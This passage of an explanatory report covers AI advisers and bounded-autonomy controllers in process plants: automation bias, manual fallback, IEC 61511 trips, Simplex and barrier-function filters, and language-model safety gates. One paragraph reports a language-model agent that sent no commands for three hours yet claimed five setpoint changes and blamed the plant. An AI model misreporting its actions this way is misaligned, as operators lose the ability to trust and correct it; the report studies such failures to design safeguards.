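Every participant faced three failures. Two affected the nitrogen that maintains the pressure in a methanol tank, and a bad enough response could make the tank implode. In one, the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup supply and regulate a pump in the meantime. The third and hardest failure was a cooling-water fault that threatened to overheat the reactor while alarms flooded the screen. Nobody in the control room could repair it, so the operator had to keep the reactor running safely for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant was supposed to have fixed the fault.

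*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an AI adviser for the same simulator. The adviser names the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds and gives the exact value to enter in the controller. An operator could succeed by copying that value, which is useful in an emergency but provides little evidence of how well operators supervise the AI.

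Amazu and colleagues also examined whether a plant's ordinary logs could be used to predict that an operator was about to fail. They recorded how quickly people took manual control, which displays and procedures they opened, and how they dealt with alarms. Some of these measures helped predict the outcome. A plant could use them to identify a struggling operator and send a second person to help, without needing eye trackers or electrodes.

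The experiment is a limited guide to real control rooms. In the nitrogen scenarios, the fault began one minute after the start, so nobody had spent months watching steady production. The participants' mean age was 25, so few can have had years of experience to lose. With 23 people in a group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. If half the operators without AI kept the plant safe, the AI would have to raise that share to about 86% to give the comparison an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

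Success with good advice also doesn't show that an operator would catch bad advice. To test that, researchers have to make the AI give wrong advice on purpose. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) did this for medical emergencies. Each participant saw 12 cases, of which three had no AI, three had information compiled by the AI, and six had both that information and the AI's recommendations. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it could make mistakes.

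A plant simulator could use the same design, but with much rarer mistakes. People soon learn to distrust an adviser that is wrong one time in four, whereas a good industrial AI might be wrong once in several hundred recommendations. A more informative test would therefore give operators weeks of correct advice and then a single dangerous mistake. Such a test is expensive because each participant provides only one useful result.

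Some power grid operators now use AI advice in real control rooms, though *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes its use by transmission operators as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded parts of the grid, and the operators choose one and carry it out. Having to compare plans may make operators think more than a single recommendation would. But if all the plans rest on the same wrong forecast, comparing them won't reveal the error.

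A European project, AI4REALNET, has drawn up a broader test programme for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the programme includes 12 scenarios, 62 performance indicators, software that simulates cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. High trust is good only if it falls when the AI is wrong, so the most useful indicator would be how many bad recommendations operators refused.

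Nuclear power has the same gap. Cho and Lee (2026) write in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that AI models now diagnose faults well, but that there has been little discussion of how to present their results to operators. Control-room research has so far concentrated on building AI that gives good advice, and the best measurements of how people respond to bad advice come from other fields.

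### How often people accept wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

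In two experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Across 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't lead them to give up right answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. People abandoned their first answer for wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

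These rates look far better than the radiologists' results, partly because they were calculated differently. The 7% covers all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Across all 40 of the later mammograms, the AI's wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points for very experienced readers and about 18 for inexperienced readers. The tasks and the AI's error rates also differed, so the comparison only hints that judging first protects people.

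Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their real job. Control-room operators are experts with a strong interest in avoiding accidents, so they may do better than the online workers, although the radiologists were experts too.

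The harm from wrong advice also has to be weighed against the benefit of right advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading medical images gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI that was right 95% of the time would prevent about 53 errors for each one it caused. If all errors cost the same, following its advice would save money. But if preventing an error saved $2,000 worth of steam and each new error ruined a $200,000 batch, the plant would lose money by following the advice.

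*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to improve results when people were the better of the two, while adding a person tended to lower them when the AI was better. Supporters of autonomy can cite this, and their argument gets stronger as AI improves. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a plant owner also needs to know about rare fatal errors. An operator who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having to catch such an error.

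As an AI becomes more reliable, operators may grow used to its being right and catch a smaller share of its errors, yet fewer errors may get through. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in every 1,000 recommendations and operators catch 60% of them, so four get through. If a better AI makes one error in 1,000 but operators catch 20%, an average of 0.8 get through. An owner who assumed that operators still caught 60% would expect 0.4, half the true number. That mistake would matter in any safety calculation that treated the AI and its supervisor as independent protections.

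### Three Mile Island and FirstEnergy

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

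About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill. Within a few minutes they sharply reduced the emergency flow. About half the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

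The human supervisors overruled the automation when it was right, which supports giving people less power to interfere. But the automation couldn't stop the leak. People stopped it more than two hours later by closing a backup valve. According to one operator's testimony, a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it. That supervisor had not spent two hours defending the first explanation, and so may have found it easier to think of another.

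In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators made the opposite mistake and kept trusting their alarms after they had failed. The US-Canadian investigators found that the company's computer staff received an automatic page when the first alarm server failed, but nobody told the control room. The staff restarted the server at 15:08, when only the first of the three lines had been lost, but didn't check with the operators whether the alarms worked again.

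Adam Stein, who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad guidance, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because no prompt appeared. FirstEnergy's error was one of omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* measured only errors of commission, as did the mammogram and pathology figures, so these experiments don't show whether people notice a fault when the AI misses it and gives no alert. Requiring approval for every action does not protect against this, because the AI proposes no action for a supervisor to review.

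### Running the plant by hand

Noticing a failure helps only if the plant can carry on without the failed system. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports results from the industrial cybersecurity survey that SANS (2026) presented on 10 November. Of the respondents, 15% said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, 34% said they could do so partially, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably said no.

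The 40% may partly reflect who answered the survey. Zorz describes the 696 respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton's *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (2026) calls them industrial security professionals, who may not know what the operators can do. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey. It also asked about losing the whole central control system, which is much worse than losing an AI, because a plant whose AI failed would normally still have its PLCs and screens.

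Even so, many companies don't test their resilience plans regularly. According to Hinton, 29% test them at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. An earlier SANS survey found that 56% had documented and practiced a plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is evidently much easier than being able to run safely for more than two days.

Managers may overestimate what their staff can do. In a separate SANS survey of security executives, 62% expected operations to continue for a time on manual controls if the office IT were fully compromised, and the other 38% expected isolated control systems to keep running indefinitely. SANS asked different questions in the two surveys and hasn't said how many executives answered, so the size of the gap between the results is uncertain. But the executives required plant managers and frontline operators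 to take part in drills in only 58% of cases, compared with 83% for office IT security.

Plants also depend heavily on a few people. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe risk. AI that captures what veterans know could reduce this dependence, but it could also hide it if the next generation of employees can run the plant only with the AI switched on.

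Operators can lose skill when using advisory AI as well as autonomous AI. An operator who spends five years entering the feed rates an AI recommends gets no practice in choosing them. Under autonomous operation, the operator doesn't even enter the rates, and so has less skill and a poorer picture of the process when they have to take over. Supporters of autonomy can avoid this problem only by designing systems that never need a person to take over quickly, as microreactor developers hope to do.

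### What might help

Regular practice without the AI is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. If the AI is worth $200,000 a year, having each of five operators run the plant without it for one eight-hour shift a month would cost about $11,000 a year, because the AI would be off about 5.5% of the time. That is cheap, but a quiet shift without the AI is poor preparation for an emergency. Simulators can reproduce emergencies, but only those that someone has anticipated.

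Instruments that the AI doesn't use, such as a separate meter on the cooling water, can reveal errors that the operator would otherwise confirm, but only if the operator is willing to believe them when they disagree with the AI's instruments. At Three Mile Island, a sensor showing the valve's actual position would have been more informative than the light. But the operators also had high temperature readings from the pipe beyond the valve, and they explained them away because the valve had been leaking before the accident.

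Operators can be required to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which addresses the passivity that Endsley and Kiris described. Stein warns that reviewers who routinely see AI output first gradually change how they review, and that the change is hard for them to notice. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already given their own estimates and still abandoned 38 right answers, so the method can't fully solve the problem. At five minutes per judgement, an operator who receives 20 recommendations a shift would also spend 100 minutes on it. Asking for a judgement on two of the 20, chosen at random, would take ten minutes and still give the operator some practice. The method suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to postpone a repair, far better than urgent ones, such as how to respond to a loss of cooling.

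Warning people that the AI makes mistakes is easier but seems to help less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers classified images of cells with help from a simulated AI that consistently misclassified one type. People without the AI misclassified 4% of that type. People with the AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when everyone worked alone. People who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified 24% of that type, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Some people had evidently learned the AI's mistake and kept making it without the AI, which is a further reason to be careful about using AI to train new operators.

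The design of the screen also affects whether operators correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A screen that lets operators accept a recommendation with one click but makes them write a paragraph to refuse it encourages them to agree. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove the difference in effort.

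An owner can also measure supervision directly by planting wrong recommendations, blocking them from reaching the equipment, and counting how many of them the operators approve. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Even if operators refused all 20 planted errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Operators who know about the tests may also check more carefully than they otherwise would, which is an advantage as long as the tests continue.

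## Whether conventional safety systems can contain an AI controller

Because operators miss some of an AI's mistakes, supporters of bounded autonomy want conventional equipment to catch them. This equipment could be a trip that shuts the process down, a simpler controller that takes over, or a filter that corrects dangerous commands before they reach a valve. Engineers can use any of these without understanding how the AI makes decisions, but they do have to understand the plant and estimate how often the AI will push it towards danger.

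### Why ordinary control gets little credit

Suppose the example reactor has a relief valve as a fourth layer of protection, behind the PLC, the alarm and the trip. Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the layers' chances of failing, which works only if the layers fail independently.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires engineers to treat ordinary control systems as fallible. They may not assume that such a system will have a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation. Where the system protects against some other failure, they may assume it cuts the risk by a factor of 10 at most. Ed Marszal explains in a podcast from Kenexis, a safety engineering company, that claiming a larger reduction makes a control loop a safety-critical controller, which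 has to meet the standard's stricter requirements.

These limits apply however reliable the AI is. Even if a vendor shows that its AI upsets the process only once in 50 years, the owner has to design the trip for an upset about every 11 years, unless the vendor develops the AI to the safety standard. If the AI upsets the process every year, the owner has to design the trip for yearly upsets.

The standard also limits how many protection layers engineers may count. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), if a fault in ordinary control starts the dangerous sequence, they may count only one other part of ordinary control as protection, and it must be independent of the part that failed. A backup controller that runs alongside the main one does not qualify, because the same fault could stop both. If an AI that sends setpoints counts as ordinary control, its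 owner could count either the PLC's limits on those setpoints or the 88 °C alarm, but not both unless one belongs to a separate safety system.

### More demands on the same trip

A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. When demands are rare, engineers estimate the accident rate like this:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

The figures below are invented and leave out the relief valve.

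| | Demands on the trip | Chance that the trip fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | One in 10 years | 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| AI with the same trip | One a year | 0.01 | One in 100 years |
| AI with a better trip | One a year | 0.001 | One in 1,000 years |

If the AI causes ten times as many demands on the trip, the trip must be ten times as reliable to keep the risk the same. IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs), and a tenfold improvement is one level. A SIL 1 function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, a SIL 2 function on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and a SIL 3 function on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Process plants rarely use SIL 4, and Primatech describes a prevailing view that it is too difficult to achieve and maintain.

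The owner could instead reduce the demands on the trip. If independent limits in the PLC blocked nine in ten of the AI's dangerous commands, the trip would again have to act once in ten years, and the accident rate would return to one in 1,000 years. This tenfold reduction is all the credit the standard allows for ordinary control. A plant whose AI caused ten upsets a year would still need the better trip.

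Making a trip ten times as reliable can be hard. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and technicians test it once a year. A fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time. Testing ten times a year would cut this to 0.1%, but each test takes work and may interrupt production. Adding a second, identical trip would cut it to about 0.01% if the two failed independently. If one fault in ten disabled both, the figure would be about 0.11%. Software faults are a particular concern because every identical copy has them. *GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for engineering and operations, cites experience from nuclear plants indicating that software faults are the main concern among shared failures. The established defence is to use a different design for the second trip.

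The multiplication stops working when demands become frequent, and IEC 61511 sets the limit at one demand a year. With 12 demands a year, the formula gives an accident about every eight years. But the trip in this example develops a hidden fault only once in 50 years, and an accident follows at the next demand. The true rate is therefore about one accident in 50 years, which is still 20 times the original risk.

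An AI that made upsets rarer would improve safety by the same arithmetic. The hard part is finding out how often it causes them.

### A simple controller in reserve

A trip protects people but loses the batch, so owners would prefer to correct the AI earlier. One way is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

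- an untrusted controller, such as an AI, that normally runs the process
- a monitor that checks whether the process is still in a state from which it can recover
- a simple, verified fallback controller that takes over before recovery becomes impossible

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. A complicated program sorts quickly, but nobody can prove that it always works. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. This arrangement always produces a correct answer and usually produces it quickly.

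Industrial control is harder because the monitor often cannot check whether a command is the best one, but it only has to check whether the fallback could still recover afterward. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight software and a second controller based on the older 747's control laws. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

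Suppose the AI moves the reactor's cooling valve directly and the fallback controller opens it fully. The AI's worst command would be to close the valve. If detecting the problem and restoring full cooling take two minutes, the monitor has to switch to the fallback by about 91 °C to keep the reactor below the trip limit of 95 °C. If they take four minutes, it has to switch by about 88 °C. A reactor at 94 °C with its valve closed has not yet crossed the limit, but the fallback can no longer prevent it from doing so. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that have not yet broken a limit from safe states, in which the controller can keep the process within its limits from then on.

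In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic safety system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person. The system needed an accurate map of the ground and a manoeuvre that engineers had already tested, but it did not need to know why the pilot had stopped responding.

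*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback only has to be simple, verified and able to keep or restore safety. It doesn't have to match the AI's performance. But Sha sets conditions that a plant can easily violate. Faults in the AI must not be able to corrupt the fallback, and the fallback must run on time and keep working during the failures its designers planned for. If the AI and the fallback share a computer and the AI overloads it, the plant may lose both.

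No general switching rule exists either. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes using the architecture with deep-learning controllers and notes that engineers have to design the rule for each system. Computing speed is less of an obstacle. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer protected a mobile robot's learned controller by choosing among several fallback controllers. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. A chemical plant allows far more time, but its behaviour is usually harder to model than a robot's.

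### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function lets a filter correct the AI gradually instead of replacing it all at once. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the mathematics. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive whenever the plant is safe. Every command must then obey a rule, which in its simplest form is:

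rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that sets how fast the plant may approach the limit. The value of h can fall quickly when the plant is far from the limit but only slowly when it is close, and it cannot fall at all at the limit, where h is zero.

Suppose engineers want to keep the reactor at or below 90 °C. They set h = 90 − T, where T is the temperature, and α = 0.2 per minute. The reactor may then warm by at most 0.2 × (90 − T) degrees a minute. Combining this with the heat the reaction produces gives the least cooling that the filter will accept:

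| Temperature | Fastest permitted warming | Heat produced | Least cooling permitted | Most cooling available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 2 °C a minute | 500 kW | None | 1,250 kW |
| 85 °C | 1 °C a minute | 707 kW | 40 kW | 1,375 kW |
| 88 °C | 0.4 °C a minute | 871 kW | 604 kW | 1,450 kW |
| 90 °C | None | 1,000 kW | 1,000 kW | 1,500 kW |

If the AI commands 700 kW of cooling at 88 °C, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it commands 400 kW, the filter raises the figure to 604 kW, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. As long as the model of the plant is right, the reactor can approach 90 °C but not pass it. If a small disturbance pushed the reactor to 91 °C, h would be −1, and the rule would require the reactor to cool by at least 0.2 °C a minute.

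The engineers could not have set the limit at 100 °C because that is above the point of no return, about 97.5 °C. At 100 °C, no command would obey the rule. The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if a permitted command exists in every state the filter has to handle.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can make a well-behaved system oscillate, drift without bound or settle in the wrong state. For example, if an AI saves energy by running the reactor hot, the filter might have to override it all day, leaving the reactor just below 90 °C. Chen and Mestres's team removed some of these unwanted resting states by designing the controller and filter together, but only for simplified systems in simulations of obstacle avoidance.

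Engineers also disagree about which design wears out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, or rapid switching back and forth, with Simplex and consider optimising filters smoother, while Jäger and colleagues attribute chatter to the filters. An owner should test either design at its limit, where valves may open and close repeatedly.

### Filters for language models

A language model is too slow for the reactor's cooling loop, but it could choose setpoints every few minutes. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys research on this arrangement and concludes that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast loop. It proposes treating the model's mistakes as disturbances of limited size, so that engineers can use existing mathematics to calculate how far those mistakes could push the process. However, most of the systems it reviews have no proof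 of stability, and a language model's mistakes have no natural size limit, so the filter has to impose one.

Written rules or a simulation can check an AI controller's proposals. Written rules are fast and can reject a command that names a pump the plant doesn't have. Vyas and colleagues point out that rules can't determine whether the cooling system can reach a new temperature setpoint. A simulation can check this, but it takes longer, so the model has time for fewer attempts. In *From Detection to Action*, control passes to the safety system if the agents don't find a safe plan in time.

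Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested the simulation method on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the column's two products. A conventional program, the gate, then simulated the next 30 minutes from a copy of the column's state and checked nine limits. If any check failed, the gate kept the last targets that had passed. In one difficult operating condition, the gate cut the worst accumulated error in purity by about 93%.

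The gate also intervened when the model had done nothing unreasonable. It intervened 590 times over 250 runs, and in 534 of those cases engineers had set the column's required purity exactly on a safety limit, which left the controller no margin. The gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, some of which were among the 534 cases.

Sometimes the model stopped pursuing the required purity. The gate limited the resulting error but didn't bring the column back to its target. Adding one line to the model's instructions worked better, cutting such failures from six runs in ten to none. Because the gate checked each proposal separately, it also caught some failures only after they had begun.

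Even with these precautions, the language model was a poor replacement for model predictive control. It did better at moving the column to new targets in unusual conditions, but built up about ten times as much error when the feed changed. The results may also overstate how well the gate works, because its forecasts came from a copy of the simulation that served as the plant, and forecasts for a real column would be less accurate.

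*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports a test on live industrial equipment that controls air temperature and humidity. In 14 runs, 61 of the language-model agent's commands reached the safety layer, which refused 25. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded a limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Many of the refused commands weren't necessarily dangerous. Eleven were for a chilled-water setpoint that the plant's documentation recommended adjusting together with a permitted one.

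The limit on total change is important because small steps add up. An AI allowed to raise the reactor's setpoint by 0.5 °C every five minutes could raise it by 6 °C in an hour unless another rule stops it.

The safety layer could not stop the agent from giving false reports. During one run, the agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five setpoint changes. When it detected that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who believed those reports could have made the wrong adjustment by hand, so control-room screens should show the setpoint from the PLC, not from the agent.

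A filter also needs data on the state of the plant. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a command to run a machine at 100 revolutions a minute, which is allowed when the light beam guarding the machine is clear and forbidden when someone is blocking it. The paper tests four language models on 15 such pairs of cases, in which the same command is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Without the machine's readings, no model could reliably tell the cases apart. With the readings and the rules, the best model classified both cases correctly in 13 of the pairs, and the others did so in 11, 4 and 0.

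A conventional program that applied the same rules was certain to get all 15 right, and did, because those rules also defined the right answers. The models were small, and a leading model would probably do better. But engineers gain little by asking a language model to apply a rule they can write down.

### When the assumptions are wrong

All these calculations depend on a model of the plant, which can become inaccurate as the plant changes. Suppose deposits have clogged the jacket, as in the earlier example, and lowered the point of no return to about 88 °C, but the barrier filter still uses the original cooling capacity. The filter would let the temperature keep rising towards 90 °C, and only the trip could then stop the runaway. Engineers could design the filter for a clogged jacket from the start, but this would give the AI less freedom while the jacket was clean.

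An AI could also cause this slow damage without breaking a limit. Running the reactor a few degrees hotter might save money every day but make deposits build up faster. Every temperature reading would be acceptable while the point of no return moved closer. The owner needs a separate limit on the jacket's condition and a rule that narrows the AI's allowed range as the jacket deteriorates.

A filter doesn't protect against hazards that nobody listed. If the reactor cools from 80 °C to 70 °C, h doubles from 10 to 20, so by this measure the reactor is safer. But overcooling can let unreacted material build up. Engineers who know this can add a limit on unreacted material if they can measure or estimate it. The managers of the Louisville caramel plant did not know of their hazard, so they would have had no reason to write a limit for it.

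The original multiplication underestimates the risk if the PLC and the trip share a sensor. Suppose they use the same thermometer, and one demand in ten arises because it sticks at a normal reading. The trip will fail every time that happens. With one demand every ten years, this adds an accident every 100 years, which is ten times the risk originally calculated. IEC 61511 requires engineers to analyse such shared parts separately. The trip should have its own thermometer, even if an AI could spot when a shared one is stuck.

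Safety trips can also cause harm. If one AI controls five reactors, the same mistake could trip them all at once. Each shutdown would be safe by itself, but together they could use up the cold liquid that quenches the reactions or release more gas than the flare can burn. Engineers normally assume that some shutdowns will happen at different times, and that assumption is less reliable when one AI controls several reactors.

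False trips are also a problem because people lose patience with them. The engineers who designed the F-16's rescue system put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Staff may similarly bypass an AI's limits if the owner sets them too tightly.

### An attack on the last defence

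Calculations of a safety system's reliability usually assume that faults occur at random, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. In 2017, attackers installed the Triton malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack in an indictment unsealed in 2022. They said the attackers had designed the malware to stop the safety system from working, but it caused two emergency shutdowns instead.

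The plant was lucky that its safety system failed by shutting everything down. If attackers can disable a trip, its probability of failure on demand rises from 0.01 to 1, and they can choose when to create the demand. An AI that controls the process would give them another way to create it. Even a SIL 3 trip offers no protection if the same stolen password gives attackers access to both the trip and the AI.

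By the time of the Triton attack, IEC 61511 already required owners to assess the security of their safety systems. Primatech calls this requirement the most notable change in the standard's second edition for people who work on process safety. The owner of a plant with an AI controller should check whether the AI and the safety system share accounts, remote connections, engineering computers or suppliers. A spring-loaded relief valve is a useful last layer because it has no software to attack, but it must still be large enough for the reaction.

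The AI should not be able to change the safety trip's program or limits, because it could disable the protection by mistake, even without an attacker.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives international guidance on combining AI with safety systems. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps to design safety functions. Bounded autonomy belongs to the second of these categories. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that a plant could certify against.

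A more detailed series, TS 22440, is meant to fill that gap with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. The planned scope also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

An owner can already apply IEC 61511 to the conventional safety trip around an AI controller without certifying the AI itself. But to decide how reliable the trip must be, the owner needs a credible estimate of how often the AI will create conditions that require the trip to act.

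## How much proof of reliability autonomy needs

Counting an AI controller's failures during a short trial is not a reliable way to find out how often it causes trouble. A controller that averages four failures a year has a 68% chance of getting through a 35-day trial without one, so operators can't use a short, clean trial to distinguish it from a controller that fails once a century.

### What failure-free running shows

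If a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). That chance is below 5% if λ is greater than about 3/T, so a controller with a failure rate that high would probably fail during a T-hour test. When a controller completes the test without failing, statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95% upper bound on its failure rate.

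| Failure-free running | Hours | Worst failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days, as in the first trial at ENEOS Materials | 840 | One in 280 hours (12 days) |
| 1 year | 8,760 | One in 2,920 hours (4 months) |
| 4 years | 35,040 | One in 11,680 hours (16 months) |
| 34 years | 300,000 | One in 100,000 hours (11 years) |

IEC 61511 lets engineers assume, at best, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for ordinary control. To confirm that rate by running an AI on one plant, a vendor would need 34 years without a dangerous failure, or about 54 years if the AI failed once. Even an AI that averaged one such failure in a million hours would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 34 years and so needing a longer test.

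Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and learns only from watching it. After any failure-free period, this observer should give the program a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. After 35 failure-free days, its chance of getting through the next year would be about 9%. An engineer with good reasons to trust the design can start from a more favourable opinion, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to claim a median of a million hours to the first failure after only 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe the claim beforehand.

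Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied much stricter requirements at NASA, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. They class one failure in 100,000 hours as moderate reliability and call it "infeasible" to quantify rates below one failure in ten million hours. A single trial therefore cannot show that a system meets a plant's target, but other kinds of testing may come closer.

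Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less over time. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves those that rarely cause failures for later.

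The formula also assumes that failures arrive at random. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software failures often don't. In their example, a program that mishandles leap days starts running on 1 March 2016, works for 35,040 hours, and fails on 29 February 2020. They conclude that statistical predictions of software failure are too optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defend using probability on the grounds that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. An owner can accept both arguments by treating 3/T as the strongest claim that a failure-free test can support by itself.

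### What the AI has to prove

The proof an owner needs depends on the protection beneath the AI. Suppose the owner will tolerate one accident in 1,000 years, as in the earlier example of the reactor's trip:

| Protection beneath the AI | Dangerous commands the owner can tolerate | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| A trip that fails 1 time in 100 | One in 10 years | 30 years |
| A trip that fails 1 time in 1,000 | One a year | 3 years |
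| The better trip, plus PLC limits that block nine in ten dangerous commands | Ten a year | 16 weeks |

The argument for bounded autonomy is strong because a few months of testing can support the AI's limited role if the safety trip is reliable and independent of the AI, and the PLC limits block most dangerous commands.

If the owner counts on the AI to handle emergencies during autonomous operation, the evidence needed is the number of emergencies it has handled, because hours without an emergency do not test that ability. If it has handled n emergencies with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in one is about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 100 emergencies, it would have to handle about 300 in a row, which would take about 150 years at a plant with two emergencies a year.

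An annex to IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, uses the same arithmetic for existing software. According to Daniels and Tudor, it calls for 300 failure-free demands at SIL 1 and 3,000 at SIL 2. The annex is advisory, and its figures are set for the strict end of each level. For a function that operates continuously, it calls for 3 million failure-free hours at SIL 1, or about 342 years.

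### Fleets, simulators and past projects

A hundred plants running the same controller would accumulate 876,000 hours in a year. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one per 292,000 hours, well below the target of one per 100,000.

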